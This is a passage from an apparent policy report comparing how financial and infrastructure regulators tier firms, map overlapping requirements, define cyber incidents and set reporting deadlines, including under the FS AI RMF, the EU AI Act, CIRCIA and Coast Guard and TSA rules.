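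A firm's size is a good guide to how much paperwork it can handle, but a less reliable guide to how much harm it could cause. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Designation of Systemically Important Market Utilities* (2012) lists four factors for deciding whether a payment or clearing system is critical: the value of the transactions it processes, its exposure to its counterparties, its links with other systems, and the effect its failure would have on markets. A clearing house with a few hundred employees can score highly on all four. The Profile combines the two approaches by using a measure of size, its 5 million cut-off, as a proxy for harm. Revenue thresholds in AI laws work in much the same way.

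### A framework that sorts banks by how they use AI

The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework uses yet another basis, how far a firm has adopted AI. The U.S. Treasury announced the framework in February 2026 in *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, and the Cyber Risk Institute publishes it. It is voluntary, and its 230 control objectives are roughly equivalent to the Profile's diagnostic statements. A reference guide gives five example controls and four examples of evidence for each objective, according to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026).

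| Stage | How the firm uses AI | Control objectives | Added at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | No AI in critical functions or business decisions | 21 | 21 |
| Minimal | Limited, low-risk use for non-critical tasks | 126 | 105 |
| Evolving | AI drives some outcomes but not critical decisions | 193 | 67 |
| Embedded | AI makes autonomous decisions in critical functions, or the firm builds its own models | 230 | 37 |

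To find its stage, a firm compares itself with statements on six subjects: business impact, governance, deployment, third-party AI, organisational goals and data sensitivity. It starts with the most advanced stage and works down, stopping at the first stage where any of the six statements fits. Its most advanced use of AI therefore determines its stage, much as a federal system's worst rating determines its tier.

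FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026) considers a hypothetical mid-sized bank that uses a chatbot to direct customers to the right help desk and gives every employee access to ChatGPT. The bank is clearly not Embedded, but whether it is Minimal or Evolving depends largely on what employees type into ChatGPT, which the bank may not know. FTI Consulting recommends Evolving, which means 193 control objectives instead of 126. KPMG's summary supports this choice because it describes Minimal as AI that does not face customers, and the chatbot does.

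The argument for sorting by use is that a bank shouldn't spend money on controls for things it doesn't do, such as monitoring models when it has no AI (American Banker, *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*). But sorting by use can rank banks in the opposite order from sorting by impact. A small lender whose model approves loans without human review has all 230 objectives to consider, while a global bank still trying out a few low-risk tools might have 126, even though a failure at the global bank could harm far more people.

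This framework is a poor fit for frontier AI developers because its drafters designed it for a different kind of company. The Cyber Risk Institute's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, describes it as developed specifically for the financial sector. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) lists the intended users as banks, credit unions, insurers, investment firms and their third-party providers. A developer that sells a model to a bank is a third-party provider, so the framework applies to it, but mainly through the bank's purchasing. FTI Consulting's examples include controls for choosing an AI vendor, agreeing service levels and monitoring performance. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, likewise tells institutions that rely on foundation models (large general-purpose models used to build other products) to use the vendor's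 documents in their own compliance systems.

If OpenAI completed the questionnaire anyway, it would fall into the Embedded tier because it builds its own models and uses them across its business. A regional bank with an in-house model for approving loans would too, and the framework would give both companies the same 230 objectives. The six subjects describe an organisation's own use of AI, and none covers what other people could do with a model after its release. That omission is sensible for a bank, but what other people could do with a released model is much of the reason for assessing a frontier developer.

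### Where tiers go wrong

The Cyber Risk Institute argues that without scaling, small institutions would bear compliance costs meant for large ones. Few people would disagree, but it is hard to settle which firms count as small and who decides.

Under the Profile, each firm decides its own tier. A lower tier means less work, so a firm has a reason to answer doubtful tiering questions in its own favour. Regulators tend to make the decision themselves when more is at stake. In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council designates critical market utilities. In the European Union, the securities regulator, ESMA, decides which foreign clearing houses are systemically important ("Tier 2") and must meet extra requirements. A drawback of official classification is that firms fight it. In 2016, the insurer MetLife persuaded a federal court to overturn its designation as systemically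 important.

Self-classification is a limited problem for the Profile because examiners can check a customer count or a market share, and the designated firms in Tier 1 did not choose their own status. Manatt lists a regulator's belief that a tier is wrong as one of the events that should make a firm reconsider it. Examiners can still ask a firm in a low tier for more, as the banking agencies confirmed in a statement published by the NCUA, which regulates credit unions. A tier also does not exempt a firm from any law.

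The AI framework leaves more room for interpretation because its stages depend on phrases such as "limited use" and "non-critical tasks". FTI Consulting points out that people in the same organisation can answer the questionnaire differently. It also notes that one step is circular, because a bank needs an inventory of its AI tools to complete the questionnaire, but building that inventory is one of the controls that come afterwards. FTI Consulting advises firms to lean towards the higher stage, and Vanta gives the same advice for impact tiers. Both companies sell compliance services, so they benefit when clients have more to comply with. The advice is still reasonable if missing a control would be worse than applying an unnecessary one.

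Any cut-off also treats nearly identical firms differently. Under version 1.0, a bank that grew from 4.9 million customer accounts to 5.1 million went from 188 statements to 262. The step from Tier 2 to Tier 1 added only 15, so placing a firm in the wrong tier mattered much more in the middle of the scale than at the top. In the AI framework, the largest jump is at the bottom, where a bank's first modest use of AI takes it from 21 objectives to 126.

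These jumps are less severe in practice than on paper. Each stage of the AI framework includes the earlier ones, so a bank keeps the work it has done. FTI Consulting also expects the bank to have some of the new controls already from managing other models and vendors. A grace period after a firm crosses a threshold would help too. The more thorough solution is to tie questions to activities, so that a firm answers questions about settling trades only if it settles trades. The Treasury's goals for suppliers partly follow this approach. It makes the jumps smaller, but the firm then has to work through many small tests instead of one short questionnaire.

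Small firms with large effects are harder to tier. In late 2023 a ransomware attack on one cloud provider, Ongoing Operations, caused outages at about 60 credit unions. The provider would have looked insignificant if judged by its number of direct customers. The Profile's question about services to other institutions should identify such a company, and CyberSaint says Tier 3 includes firms that act as "critical nodes" for their sector. However, the CEMLA slides define Tier 3 firms as both interconnected and holding between 1 and 5 million accounts, and a supplier might not have that many. CyberSaint suggests that firms ask the sector's coordinating council whether they qualify.

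Assigning every firm to the right tier would still miss risks that many firms share. If 500 community banks rely on the same AI model, each belongs in Tier 4, but a fault in the model could affect all of them at once. The Cyber Risk Institute acknowledges this in its submission to the Financial Stability Board, which asks regulators to treat such concentration as a risk to the whole system, not only as a vendor problem for each firm. It would help to ask the supplier more questions, but probably not to ask more of each bank.

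A firm's tier can also become out of date. Manatt's list of reasons to reconsider a tier includes rapid growth, an acquisition, a new line of business and a change in the threats a firm faces. The list is sound, but someone at the firm has to notice the change. A change in AI use is much easier to miss than an acquisition, because a single employee who pastes customer records into a chatbot may have moved the bank up a stage without telling anyone. The cut-offs can also become out of date. The 5 percent and 5 million thresholds are the same in the CEMLA slides of 2019 and in Vanta's guide of 2026, whereas regulators adjust the asset limits for intermediate small banks every year for inflation.

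Regulators may not agree on the tiers. The Cyber Risk Institute warns that banks operating across borders may struggle to reconcile the Financial Stability Board's approach to AI risk with national regimes that classify risks differently. If one regulator considers a bank's AI system high-risk and another doesn't, the bank has to prepare the longer set of answers, even if both regulators take their questions from the same list.

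## Which definitions must regulators share before one answer can serve them all?

Suppose a bank had three problems in one quarter. A faulty software update took its payments offline for a morning, a thief copied an encrypted file of customer records, and the security team found signs of an intruder but could not yet tell whether the intruder had done any harm. If regulators use a shared question set to ask how many incidents the bank had, it could truthfully answer anything from zero to three, depending on the definition of "incident".

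Regulators may define other words differently too. A payments regulator might call a system critical if payments stop without it, while a consumer regulator might care more about the system that stores customers' addresses. "Severe risk" can mean severe for the bank or for everyone else, and laws on frontier AI developers have their own definitions of catastrophic and systemic risk. American rules for transport and other infrastructure already contain conflicting definitions. Duplicate questions waste time, but they reveal these differences. If regulators share a single question, the bank can answer it truthfully and still mislead one of them, and that regulator would have no reason to ask again.

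### Five relations between two provisions

Many crosswalks, the tables that link one framework's provisions to another's, record only that two provisions are related. NIST's guidance, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), points out that such a link doesn't show whether the provisions are equivalent, one is part of the other, or they merely overlap. The reader still has to study both documents. One of the more informative methods it describes uses five relations from set theory.

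| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Example of A | Example of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Same content, perhaps in different words | List all software | Keep a complete software inventory |
| Subset | B contains all of A and more | List all software | List all software and hardware |
| Superset | A contains all of B and more | List all software and hardware | List all hardware |
| Partial overlap ("intersects with") | Each contains something the other lacks | List all software and hardware | List all hardware and suppliers |
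| None | No shared content | List all software | Train all staff |

A "yes" to a shared question settles a regulator's rule if the question covers everything the rule requires. If it covers only part, the regulator has to ask about the rest. For example, the Profile's statement on penetration testing only partially overlaps with New York's rule because it lacks the annual minimum, so New York's regulator has to ask about that separately.

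The mapper also has to choose whether to compare provisions by their wording, their meaning, or what happens when a firm carries them out. Scarfone and colleagues want each mapping to specify which. They give the example of two NIST frameworks, one for cybersecurity and one for privacy, with nearly identical provisions on managing identities and credentials. One provision refers to "users" and the other to "individuals", so they only overlap in wording. They are equal in meaning if both frameworks intend the same people, but one is a subset of the other if some individuals are not users. NIST's own mapping treats them as equal in meaning, a conclusion a mapper can reach only by checking how each framework uses its term elsewhere.

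### Overlaps do not chain

Comparing *n* rules with each other takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 190 for 20 rules. Linking each rule to one central framework takes only 20. Crosswalk builders therefore have a strong reason to use a central framework as a hub, as the Profile does. Problems arise when somebody uses the hub to map one rule to another.

Suppose that regulator A wants to hear about stolen records and ransom payments, the hub covers ransom payments and outages, and regulator C wants to hear about outages and damaged equipment:

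A = {stolen records, ransom payments}

Hub = {ransom payments, outages}

C = {outages, damaged equipment}

A overlaps with the hub because both include ransom payments, and the hub overlaps with C because both include outages, but A and C do not overlap. A compliance officer or program following the crosswalk's links will still get from A to C in two steps, and might treat a report written for one regulator as sufficient for the other.

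Some relations do carry over:

| A and the hub | The hub and C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any relation | A has the same relation to C as the hub does |
| A is a subset of the hub | The hub is a subset of C | A is a subset of C |
| A is a subset of the hub | C is a subset of the hub | Nothing: they may be equal or share nothing |
| Partial overlap | The hub is a subset of C | They share something |
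| Partial overlap | Partial overlap | Nothing |

The third row matters most for a shared question set, whose drafters want every rule to fit inside the central statement. If they succeed, a "yes" to that statement satisfies both A and C, even when A and C have nothing in common. But C cannot necessarily rely on an examination carried out for A, so a hub is better suited to shared questions than to reciprocity.

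Even for shared questions, the central statement has to contain the rules in full. A vague statement can cover a wide topic without doing so. For example, "regular" testing sounds broader than annual testing but requires less.

Scarfone and colleagues give a similar warning about another type of mapping, in which one provision "supports" another. Users should not assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C, since each mapping has its own purpose and assumptions. They advise mappers to write these down and to have other experts review a sample, which reduces the effect of one person's bias. They also note that software cannot automatically convert a partial overlap into a more informative relation, because the label does not specify what overlaps. It would help if crosswalks listed the parts on each side that do not overlap, since regulators still have to ask about those.

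### A model definition of an incident

In a September 2023 report to Congress, the Department of Homeland Security proposed a model definition of a reportable cyber incident. Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023) puts the number of federal reporting requirements at 45. The agencies behind them used thresholds such as "substantial loss", "disruption" and "serious impact", according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024), and some also counted incidents that a firm was still investigating.

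Under the DHS model, a firm reports an incident that leads to, or could reasonably lead to, any of four results, which the law firm Wiley lists in *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023). They are a substantial loss of a network's confidentiality, integrity or availability; disruption to the firm's business; exposure of personal information about a significant number of people; and possible disruption to other critical infrastructure. Incidents under investigation are reportable, but Skadden notes that breaches of adequately encrypted data are not. The bank from the beginning of this section would probably have to report its intruder, but not the theft of the encrypted file.

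The model would remove some disagreements, but it leaves "substantial" and "significant" to interpretation. Two agencies could adopt identical text and still set thresholds of 500 and 500,000 people.

Reporting deadlines were just as inconsistent, ranging from one hour to 60 days in Wiley's summary. GAO adds that some agencies accept reports as late as the end of the calendar year. DHS proposed a standard deadline of 72 hours, with less time for incidents that disrupt national critical functions and possibly more when a firm has lost personal data without further harm to its business. Firms could also delay telling the public if law enforcement found that disclosure would be dangerous.

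A common deadline is of little use unless regulators also agree on what starts the clock. Suppose a bank with a 72-hour reporting deadline notices strange traffic at 9 a.m. on Monday and concludes at 9 a.m. on Wednesday that it has had a reportable incident. The report is due on Thursday morning if the clock starts at detection, but on Saturday morning if it starts when the bank reasonably believes an incident has occurred. DHS accordingly recommended objective criteria for starting the clock, and consistent meanings for terms such as "initial report" and "notification".

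CISA, the part of DHS that helped to prepare the report, said in April 2024 that it had tried to use the model definition in its proposed rule under CIRCIA as far as was practicable and consistent with its legal authority and the rule's purpose. The two definitions nevertheless appear to overlap only partially. According to National Law Review, CISA's definition requires an incident to be substantial and to "actually" jeopardise information or systems without lawful authority. The bank might therefore not have to report its intruder until the investigation had found real harm, and its own faulty update would not count because nobody acted without authority. CISA's wording also covers serious effects on safety, which the model does not name separately.

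Agencies also need legal permission to adopt a common definition. GAO reports that DHS asked Congress to remove any statutory barriers to using the model definition. CISA's final wording may be closer to that definition than its proposal was, but the rule was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

### Sharing the facts without the threshold

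The Financial Stability Board's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) standardises the contents of an incident report. It defines 87 items of information, such as the affected services, the cause and the lessons learned, but leaves each authority to decide what triggers a report and when it is due.

The format covers "operational incidents", meaning events involving a firm's people, processes, systems, facilities or suppliers that have harmed the firm and call for response and recovery. This includes the bank's faulty update and probably the stolen file, but not the intruder, unless the bank determines that the intruder did harm. According to the FSB, only some operational incidents are reportable, and which ones varies between authorities.

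This approach suggests that regulators need at least common definitions of the facts, such as when an outage starts and who counts as an affected customer, but not necessarily a common view of which facts are serious. If the bank reports that an outage stopped payments for four hours and affected 20,000 customers, one regulator can apply a threshold of two hours and another a threshold of 50,000 customers. If the bank reports only that the outage was "significant", neither regulator can apply its threshold.

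Even facts can be difficult to standardise. The FSB could use international codes for countries and currencies, but it found no suitable existing classification for the type of firm making the report, so it allowed each authority to use its own. Two reports can therefore have the same "entity type" field but use categories that can't be compared. Authorities can also omit 39 of the 87 items or adopt only some of the definitions.

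Regulators and firms developed FIRE together over 18 months and tested it on different types of incident. The main uncertainty is adoption, which is voluntary. GFMA (2024) worried that uneven adoption would leave firms running new processes for FIRE alongside their old ones, but was encouraged that the Bank of England had designed its proposed reporting template to work with FIRE as far as possible. The FSB plans a workshop, probably in 2027, to review how the format has worked.

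CISA has also adopted a shared vocabulary for reporting facts. Its updated voluntary reporting form, released on 9 November 2026, uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. According to MeriTalk, this makes it easier to connect incidents that might otherwise seem unrelated. Two firms can use the same term for an attack technique even if they disagree about how much damage it did.

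The US Treasury's AI Lexicon of February 2026 is a more general attempt at common vocabulary. The Treasury released it for the financial sector together with the AI framework that sorts banks by how they use AI. A glossary can prevent a bank's engineers, lawyers and examiners from using the same AI term in different senses, but it cannot change legal definitions. A bank covered by the EU AI Act would still have to use the Act's definition of a high-risk system.

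### Where AI mappings fail silently

Dhiman (2026) argues in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that a common vocabulary would solve only part of the problem for AI. The paper compares three documents that companies often try to follow together: the EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Their topics overlap heavily, with all three covering risk management, documentation, human oversight and suppliers, but Dhiman argues that they differ in ways that make some mappings between them "silently fail".

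| | EU AI Act | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Binding law | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary standard with certification |
| What it governs | AI systems, and the companies that supply or use them | The process of managing risk over a system's life | The organisation's management system |
| How it treats risk | Legal categories, set in advance by intended use | Measured in context and revised | Assessed by the organisation and continually improved |
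| Typical evidence | Technical documents and a conformity assessment | The organisation's own records of outcomes | A certificate and audit trail |

A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants, one of Dhiman's two worked examples, might obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If a crosswalk links the standard's data controls to Article 10 of the AI Act, which covers data governance, a compliance officer might mark Article 10 as complete. But the certificate shows that the bank has a sound system for managing its AI, while Article 10 applies to the data behind the credit-scoring system itself. The crosswalk doesn't reveal this gap because both provisions are about data.

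A company might also treat its certificate as proof that it complies with the Act, which Dhiman calls a "category error" with consequences for liability. Under Article 40 of the Act, following harmonised standards will create a presumption of conformity once the EU adopts them. Until then, certification and legal conformity remain separate. Legislators can also remove a link between a standard and the law. Colorado's original AI Act recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. A company that relied on the link had to check it again, although neither framework had changed.

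Risk is harder still to map. The AI Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses, so the bank's system is legally high-risk whatever the bank's tests show. An assessment under the NIST framework might conclude that little risk remains after the bank's safeguards. Both conclusions can be correct, but a crosswalk that treats "high risk" as the same thing in each framework would force the bank to discard one of them. Averaging the two would produce a rating that has no meaning in either framework. Dhiman therefore recommends recording the result under each of the three frameworks separately.

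Dhiman's proposed taxonomy lets a company keep one library of controls and evidence without merging the frameworks. It separates five layers: each framework's purpose, scope, treatment of risk, required controls and expected evidence. It then groups the controls into eight subjects, such as data governance and human oversight, and links each control to its sources and to the evidence. The other worked example is software that decides which medical scans a radiologist should see first. One risk assessment serves all three frameworks, but the system's legal classification stays high-risk even if the measured risk is low. Keeping the layers separate also makes updates easier. When the EU postponed its duties for systems like credit scoring to December 2027, a company using this structure would have needed to change the date but not the controls.

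The argument about silent failure is convincing because each type of error is easy to reproduce. Dhiman does not count how many published crosswalks contain these errors, so their frequency is unknown. The table of eight subjects also falls short of NIST's guidance, because it places Article 10 next to the data controls in ISO/IEC 42001 without specifying whether they are equal, one contains the other, or they partly overlap. Dhiman warns readers about the difference in the surrounding text, but a compliance officer who copied only the table would have another crosswalk that doesn't specify how the requirements relate.

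Dhiman, the paper's only author, acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the taxonomy in long-term field studies or controlled experiments. The paper does not report any independent coders repeating the mappings or any trial with a regulator. It proposes a useful next step, which is to apply the taxonomy to real systems and measure how much duplication it removes and how many gaps it finds, compared with running separate compliance programmes.

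### Labelling the strength of each match

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, July 2026) describes a taxonomy by Eticas, a company that audits AI systems. The taxonomy divides AI risks into 70 subcategories, with links to 18 other frameworks. Each link has one of five labels: exact, close, broad, narrow or related. A broad match means that the other framework's concept is broader than Eticas's, and a narrow match means the reverse.

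The labels come from SKOS, a web standard for linking vocabularies. Under SKOS, exact matches can be chained across vocabularies, but close matches cannot, because small differences could add up. A program that follows the standard will therefore not infer that two frameworks match just because each is close to the same Eticas category.

The paper's main example is the risk that an AI system produces worse outcomes for protected groups, such as people of a particular race or with disabilities. Eticas links this risk to ten entries in eight frameworks, with nine close matches, one broad match and no exact ones. Galdon Clavell and colleagues explain that a harm is a different kind of thing from a control. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to conduct an impact assessment, but the organisation could do so while its system continued to discriminate.

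The taxonomy also sorts the 18 frameworks by weight into three tiers. The compliance tier contains laws and standards against which an auditor can assess conformity, the reference tier contains guidance such as NIST's, and the third contains academic work and vocabularies. This helps readers distinguish a link to the AI Act from a link to a research database. But the compliance tier includes both the AI Act, which is binding, and ISO/IEC 42001, which is voluntary, so a reader who relied on the tier alone could still make the error about legal status that Dhiman describes.

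Eticas also records missing matches. Its taxonomy covers seven of the 12 risks in NIST's guidance on generative AI directly and four partially. It left the remaining risk, intellectual property, as a gap instead of adding a weak link. The taxonomy also includes risks from AI agents, which plan and act with little human involvement. For these, Eticas found only weak matches in the AI Act and none in ISO/IEC 42001. A developer of such agents could therefore answer every question derived from these two documents and still leave much of the risk undescribed.

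One label in the main example shows why a second opinion would be useful. Eticas calls the link between discriminatory outcomes and Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, which bans social scoring, a close match. The same paper also describes that article as distinct from the Act's general duty on bias and narrower than it, so another coder might reasonably have chosen "narrow".

Eticas's own auditors review the mappings by hand, and the paper reports no check by independent coders or regulators. It does report a test on public benchmark data. GPT-4-0314, an older OpenAI model, never disclosed email addresses from its input under the simplest condition, but did so 84 percent of the time after three examples of such disclosure. This tested how Eticas turns measurements into grades, and the results don't depend on whether the links to the AI Act are correct. Galdon Clavell and colleagues disclose a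 commercial interest, since Eticas sells audits that use the taxonomy.

As a basic check of either taxonomy, two people could independently label the same pairs of provisions. Their raw rate of agreement could be misleading, however. If both labelled 90 percent of pairs "close" and the rest "broad", they would agree on 82 percent by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Agreement would also not guarantee that a regulator found the mapping useful. To test its usefulness, somebody could give examiners a firm's answers to the shared questions and record how often they had to ask for more.

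## Why do agencies with different statutes keep their own requirements?

After the Department of Homeland Security proposed its model definition of a cyber incident, three agencies inside the department drafted different reporting rules. The Coast Guard oversees the security of ports and shipping. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees airports, pipelines, railways and buses. CISA is writing the rule for CIRCIA, which covers every critical sector. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), which compares the three rules, identifies maritime terminals that also handle pipelines as an especially hard case, because one terminal could fall under all three.

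### One attack under three rules

Suppose ransomware locks the computers that run a terminal's fuel pumps at 6 a.m. on a Monday. By 8 a.m. the operator believes it has had a reportable incident, and at noon on Wednesday it pays a ransom. If TSA and CISA finalise their rules as proposed, the operator will have four deadlines:

- Monday morning: notify the National Response Center, the Coast Guard's round-the-clock reporting line, "without delay".
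- Tuesday, 8 a.m.: report to CISA under TSA's rule, which allows 24 hours.
- Thursday, 8 a.m.: report to CISA under CIRCIA, which allows 72 hours.
- Thursday, noon: report the ransom payment to CISA, within 24 hours of paying.

CIRCIA lets the operator combine the last two reports because it paid before its 72 hours ran out. The operator must then keep sending CISA any substantial new information until it tells CISA that the incident is over.

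| | Coast Guard | TSA | CISA, under CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since July 2025, with some duties starting later | Proposed in November 2024 | Proposed in April 2024 |
| Who must comply | Ships, ports and offshore facilities that need a maritime security plan | About 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators | About 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors |
| Recipient of reports | National Response Center; for some firms also CISA and the FBI | CISA; TSA for physical security | CISA |
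| Possible harm | Reportable if an incident under investigation could reasonably cause it | Reportable if an incident is likely to affect operational systems | Not enough; the harm or unauthorised access must have occurred |
| Security plan | Cybersecurity plan that the Coast Guard must approve | Risk management programme that TSA must approve; bus operators exempt | None |
| Named officer | Cybersecurity officer | Cybersecurity coordinator and accountable executive | None |
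| Enforcement | Civil and criminal penalties, denial of entry to port | Civil penalties, refusal to approve a plan | Subpoenas, court action, exclusion from federal contracts |

The Congressional Research Service worries that such an operator might have to report to three agencies, but CISA receives most of the repeated reports. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025), the final rule for ports and ships, explains that onshore facilities already have to report under an older regulation, which also requires them to tell CISA and the FBI. The new reporting duty covers facilities outside that regulation, such as offshore platforms. The National Response Center also passes each report to CISA immediately. CISA could therefore receive four reports of the same attack by Thursday: one from the operator and one from the National Response Center on Monday,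 one under TSA's rule, and one under CIRCIA.

The Coast Guard says its reports and CISA's serve "complementary but distinct operational purposes". Its local commander may have to keep ships away from the terminal or protect people nearby, so a short phone call on Monday is more useful to the commander than a thorough report on Thursday. CISA wants technical details that it can compare with attacks in other sectors. These different needs are a good reason to have both the Monday call and the Thursday report, but they don't explain why the operator should also write to CISA on Tuesday.

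Reporting is probably a small part of the cost. The Congressional Research Service gives an estimate of $1.4 billion over 11 years for CIRCIA, or about $4,400 per covered organisation. The estimate for TSA's rule is $2.14 billion over 10 years, or about $7.3 million per operator. The averages are not directly comparable, because many organisations under CIRCIA will have nothing to report and TSA selected operators for their high risk. Still, the gap suggests that the terminal would save more from compatible security plans than from a common incident form. The terminal shows how the rules can overlap, but it is unclear how many facilities fall under more than one of them.

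### What Congress fixed and what the agencies chose

| Requirement | Where it comes from | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours to report an incident to CISA | CIRCIA | Congress |
| 24 hours to report a ransom payment | CIRCIA | Congress |
| 24 hours for pipeline operators | TSA's proposal, in line with its emergency directives | TSA |
| "Without delay" for ports and ships | Maritime regulations, one of which President Biden amended in 2024 | The Coast Guard or the president |
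| CISA counts only harm or access that has occurred | CIRCIA | Congress |
| The Coast Guard also counts possible harm | The Coast Guard's own definition | The Coast Guard |
| The National Response Center receives reports | The Coast Guard's decision, after comments for and against | The Coast Guard |
| CISA requires no security plans | CIRCIA, which deals only with reporting | Congress |

CIRCIA gives firms 72 hours to report, and CISA may not require a report any earlier. Unless Congress amends the law, 72 hours is therefore the only deadline all three agencies could share. A shared deadline would be simpler for operators, but the Coast Guard might not learn until Thursday that a terminal had lost control of its fuel pumps on Monday. Operators could meet all three deadlines for the attack itself by filing a sufficiently detailed report on Monday, though they would still have to report any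 ransom they paid later.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the Coast Guard declined to adopt CIRCIA's definition of an incident. The Coast Guard's wording still closely follows the Department of Homeland Security's own model definition. It includes the same four results and counts incidents under investigation that "can reasonably lead to" them. It also adds a fifth category for incidents that might otherwise cause a transportation security incident, a legal term for events such as major loss of life or disruption to transport.

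CISA had less freedom to follow the department's model because CIRCIA requires a reportable incident to involve the actual "occurrence" of specified kinds of harm or unauthorised access. The Coast Guard could match either the model or CIRCIA on this point, but not both.

### Legal limits on merging the rules

The Secretary of Homeland Security could direct the three agencies to align their requirements wherever their statutes leave them a choice, but no official has that power over every federal regulator. CIRCIA set up a Cyber Incident Reporting Council to harmonise federal reporting, but under the U.S. Code this gives no federal body any additional regulatory authority. CIRCIA also preserves every other agency's existing powers over cybersecurity. CISA therefore can't use CIRCIA to overrule the Coast Guard, which must still carry out its duties under maritime law even if CISA does something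 similar.

An agency that keeps its own requirements can still accept evidence prepared for another agency, but it may not want to. One commenter told the U.S. Coast Guard that some ships' control systems already have to meet Defense Department requirements, and asked what exceptions would prevent duplicate documents. The Coast Guard refused a blanket exemption and asked for documentation "specifically showing compliance" with its own rule. Shipowners may reuse the underlying work, base their plans on any framework, and apply for a waiver or a finding that another measure is equivalent, but they have to make the case to the Coast Guard each time.

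Procedure is another obstacle, because a changed rule must normally go through notice and comment and then wait at least 30 days before it takes effect. The Coast Guard finished its rule in January 2025, while CISA was still working on its rule under CIRCIA. If CISA's final definition differs from its proposal, the Coast Guard would have to start a new rulemaking to match it, and CISA could revise its rule again in the meantime.

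This process is slow, but it catches mistakes. The Coast Guard proposed quarterly cybersecurity drills but reduced them to two a year after operators objected. It also dropped a requirement to lock users out of control systems after repeated failed logins. Commenters had pointed out that a lockout could keep a crew from its own equipment during an emergency.

Since 2024, agencies have also had less room to reinterpret their statutes. For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what the law means. If CISA wanted to match the Coast Guard by requiring reports of possible harm, it would have to persuade a court that this was the best reading of a statute that refers to an "occurrence". The benefits of a common definition would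 not be enough. Common definitions are still possible after *Loper Bright* because Congress can expressly leave a choice to an agency, but Congress may have to draft more specific laws if it wants them.

Congress had protected members of some independent commissions, such as the FTC, from dismissal except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. This limited a president's ability to make them follow a government-wide policy. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss two FTC commissioners without such a reason. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) explains that the Court overruled nearly all that was left of the 1935 decision on which independent agencies had relied. The governors of the Federal Reserve are an exception, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Supreme Court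 backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies—except for Federal Reserve* (2026).

The ruling lets a president who wants common cybersecurity rules put much more pressure on the FTC, and probably on the SEC. The Federal Reserve, which the White House cannot direct in the same way, would still regulate banks. The ruling also doesn't give commissions any new powers to cooperate, so even at the FTC, new commissioners would have to apply the same statutes and follow the same rulemaking procedure.

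### What investors need to know

The SEC's disclosure rule is the clearest example of a requirement that a security report cannot replace. If a publicly traded oil company owns the terminal, it must tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of determining that the incident is *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* confirms that this duty will continue alongside CIRCIA.

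The SEC's test has little to do with how serious the attack is for the port. If the company has forty terminals and one closes for a day, investors may hardly care, although the Coast Guard and CISA would. The reporting deadlines also start running at different times. The company might report to CISA on Thursday but need another two weeks to work out whether lost contracts and repairs will noticeably reduce its profits.

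The audiences are even harder to reconcile. CIRCIA exempts reports from freedom of information laws, and CISA must remove the victim's name before it shares information from a report with the public or other companies. A company's shareholders would therefore learn nothing from even a perfect report to CISA. If the SEC accepted the same report and published it, future attackers could learn which defences had failed. The company's lawyers would presumably make the text as vague as the law allowed, and CISA would lose the details it needs.

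The two agencies could still share definitions of basic facts, as the Financial Stability Board's format does, but they would need separate documents and separate decisions about whether to report. Nick Leiserson, a former White House cyber official whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, called the trade-off "a coordination problem inside the government". That fairly describes the two reports to CISA, but with securities disclosure, investors would lose out.

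### CIRCIA's exception for similar reports

CIRCIA, which Congress passed in March 2022, does not state its purpose. In its proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), CISA infers the purpose from the law's text and history, concluding that the reports the law requires should help it spot trends, warn other potential victims, assist firms under attack and support efforts to disrupt the attackers.

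Much of this depends on having many reports from many sectors. CISA considered covering practically every organisation in a critical sector, which could have meant most of the country's roughly 35 million legal entities. It rejected this as too burdensome and instead proposed criteria based on size and sector. TSA's purpose is to protect particular transport systems, so covering 293 operators is enough.

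A CIRCIA report must describe the affected systems, the weaknesses the attacker exploited, the defences in place, the attacker's methods and the kinds of data taken, where these apply and the firm knows them. In return, nobody can sue a firm merely for submitting a required report, and courts and regulators cannot use the report as evidence. If a firm fails to report, CISA can request the information and then issue a subpoena. Information a firm hands over only under subpoena has less protection, because CISA may pass it to prosecutors or regulators.

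The law also includes an exception meant to avoid duplicate reports. A firm need not report to CISA if another law, regulation or contract already requires it to send "substantially similar" information to another federal agency within a substantially similar time. The exception applies only once CISA and that agency have an agreement and a working way to share the reports. Once the final rule takes effect, the U.S. Code will require agencies, including independent ones, to forward the incident reports they receive to CISA within 24 hours.

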